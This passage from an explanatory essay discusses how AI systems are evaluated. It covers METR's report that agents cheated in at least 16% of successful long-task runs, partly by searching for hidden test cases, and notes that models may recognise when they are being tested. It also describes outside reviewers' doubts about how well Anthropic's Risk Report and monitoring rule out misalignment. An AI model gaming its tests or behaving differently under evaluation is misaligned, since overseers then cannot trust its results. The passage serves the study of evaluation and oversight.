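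Some answers can be checked without a human judge. Code can be run against a set of tests, and a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. Understanding people won't help an AI get a false step past a proof checker, although someone still has to confirm that it checked the theorem they wanted. Progress has been fastest on this kind of work. METR (2026) mentions agents that can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks.

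Replacing the human evaluator with automated tests leaves an AI no person to mislead, but it can still exploit the tests. In the METR report that URIBurner summarises, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, and agents searched for hidden test cases. This kind of cheating is usually easier to detect than a persuasive falsehood, because a person who reads the transcript can see that the agent searched for the tests. But someone has to read the transcript, and AISI warns that the extra checking slows evaluators down while developers release models faster.

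Automatic checks also cover only part of what people want from AI. Nobody has an answer key for checking a transit plan whose faults take ten years to appear, or for checking whether an AI system is safe.

### What outside reviewers could conclude about Anthropic's models

A misled evaluator would do the most damage when judging whether a system is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and examined by outsiders that year, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that its tests have missed. It lists reasons why this could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

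Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

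This is a judgement by experienced evaluators, not a measurement. It shows that the tests alone couldn't support the conclusion, but not that any model had deceived Anthropic. If the models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, that reassurance will weaken as they improve, and evaluators will need better tests to replace it.

The reviewers were also in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, though it redacted nothing. Even this limited access let them see examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

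METR got more access to study a different question: how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of much of that evidence, which had several plausible interpretations.
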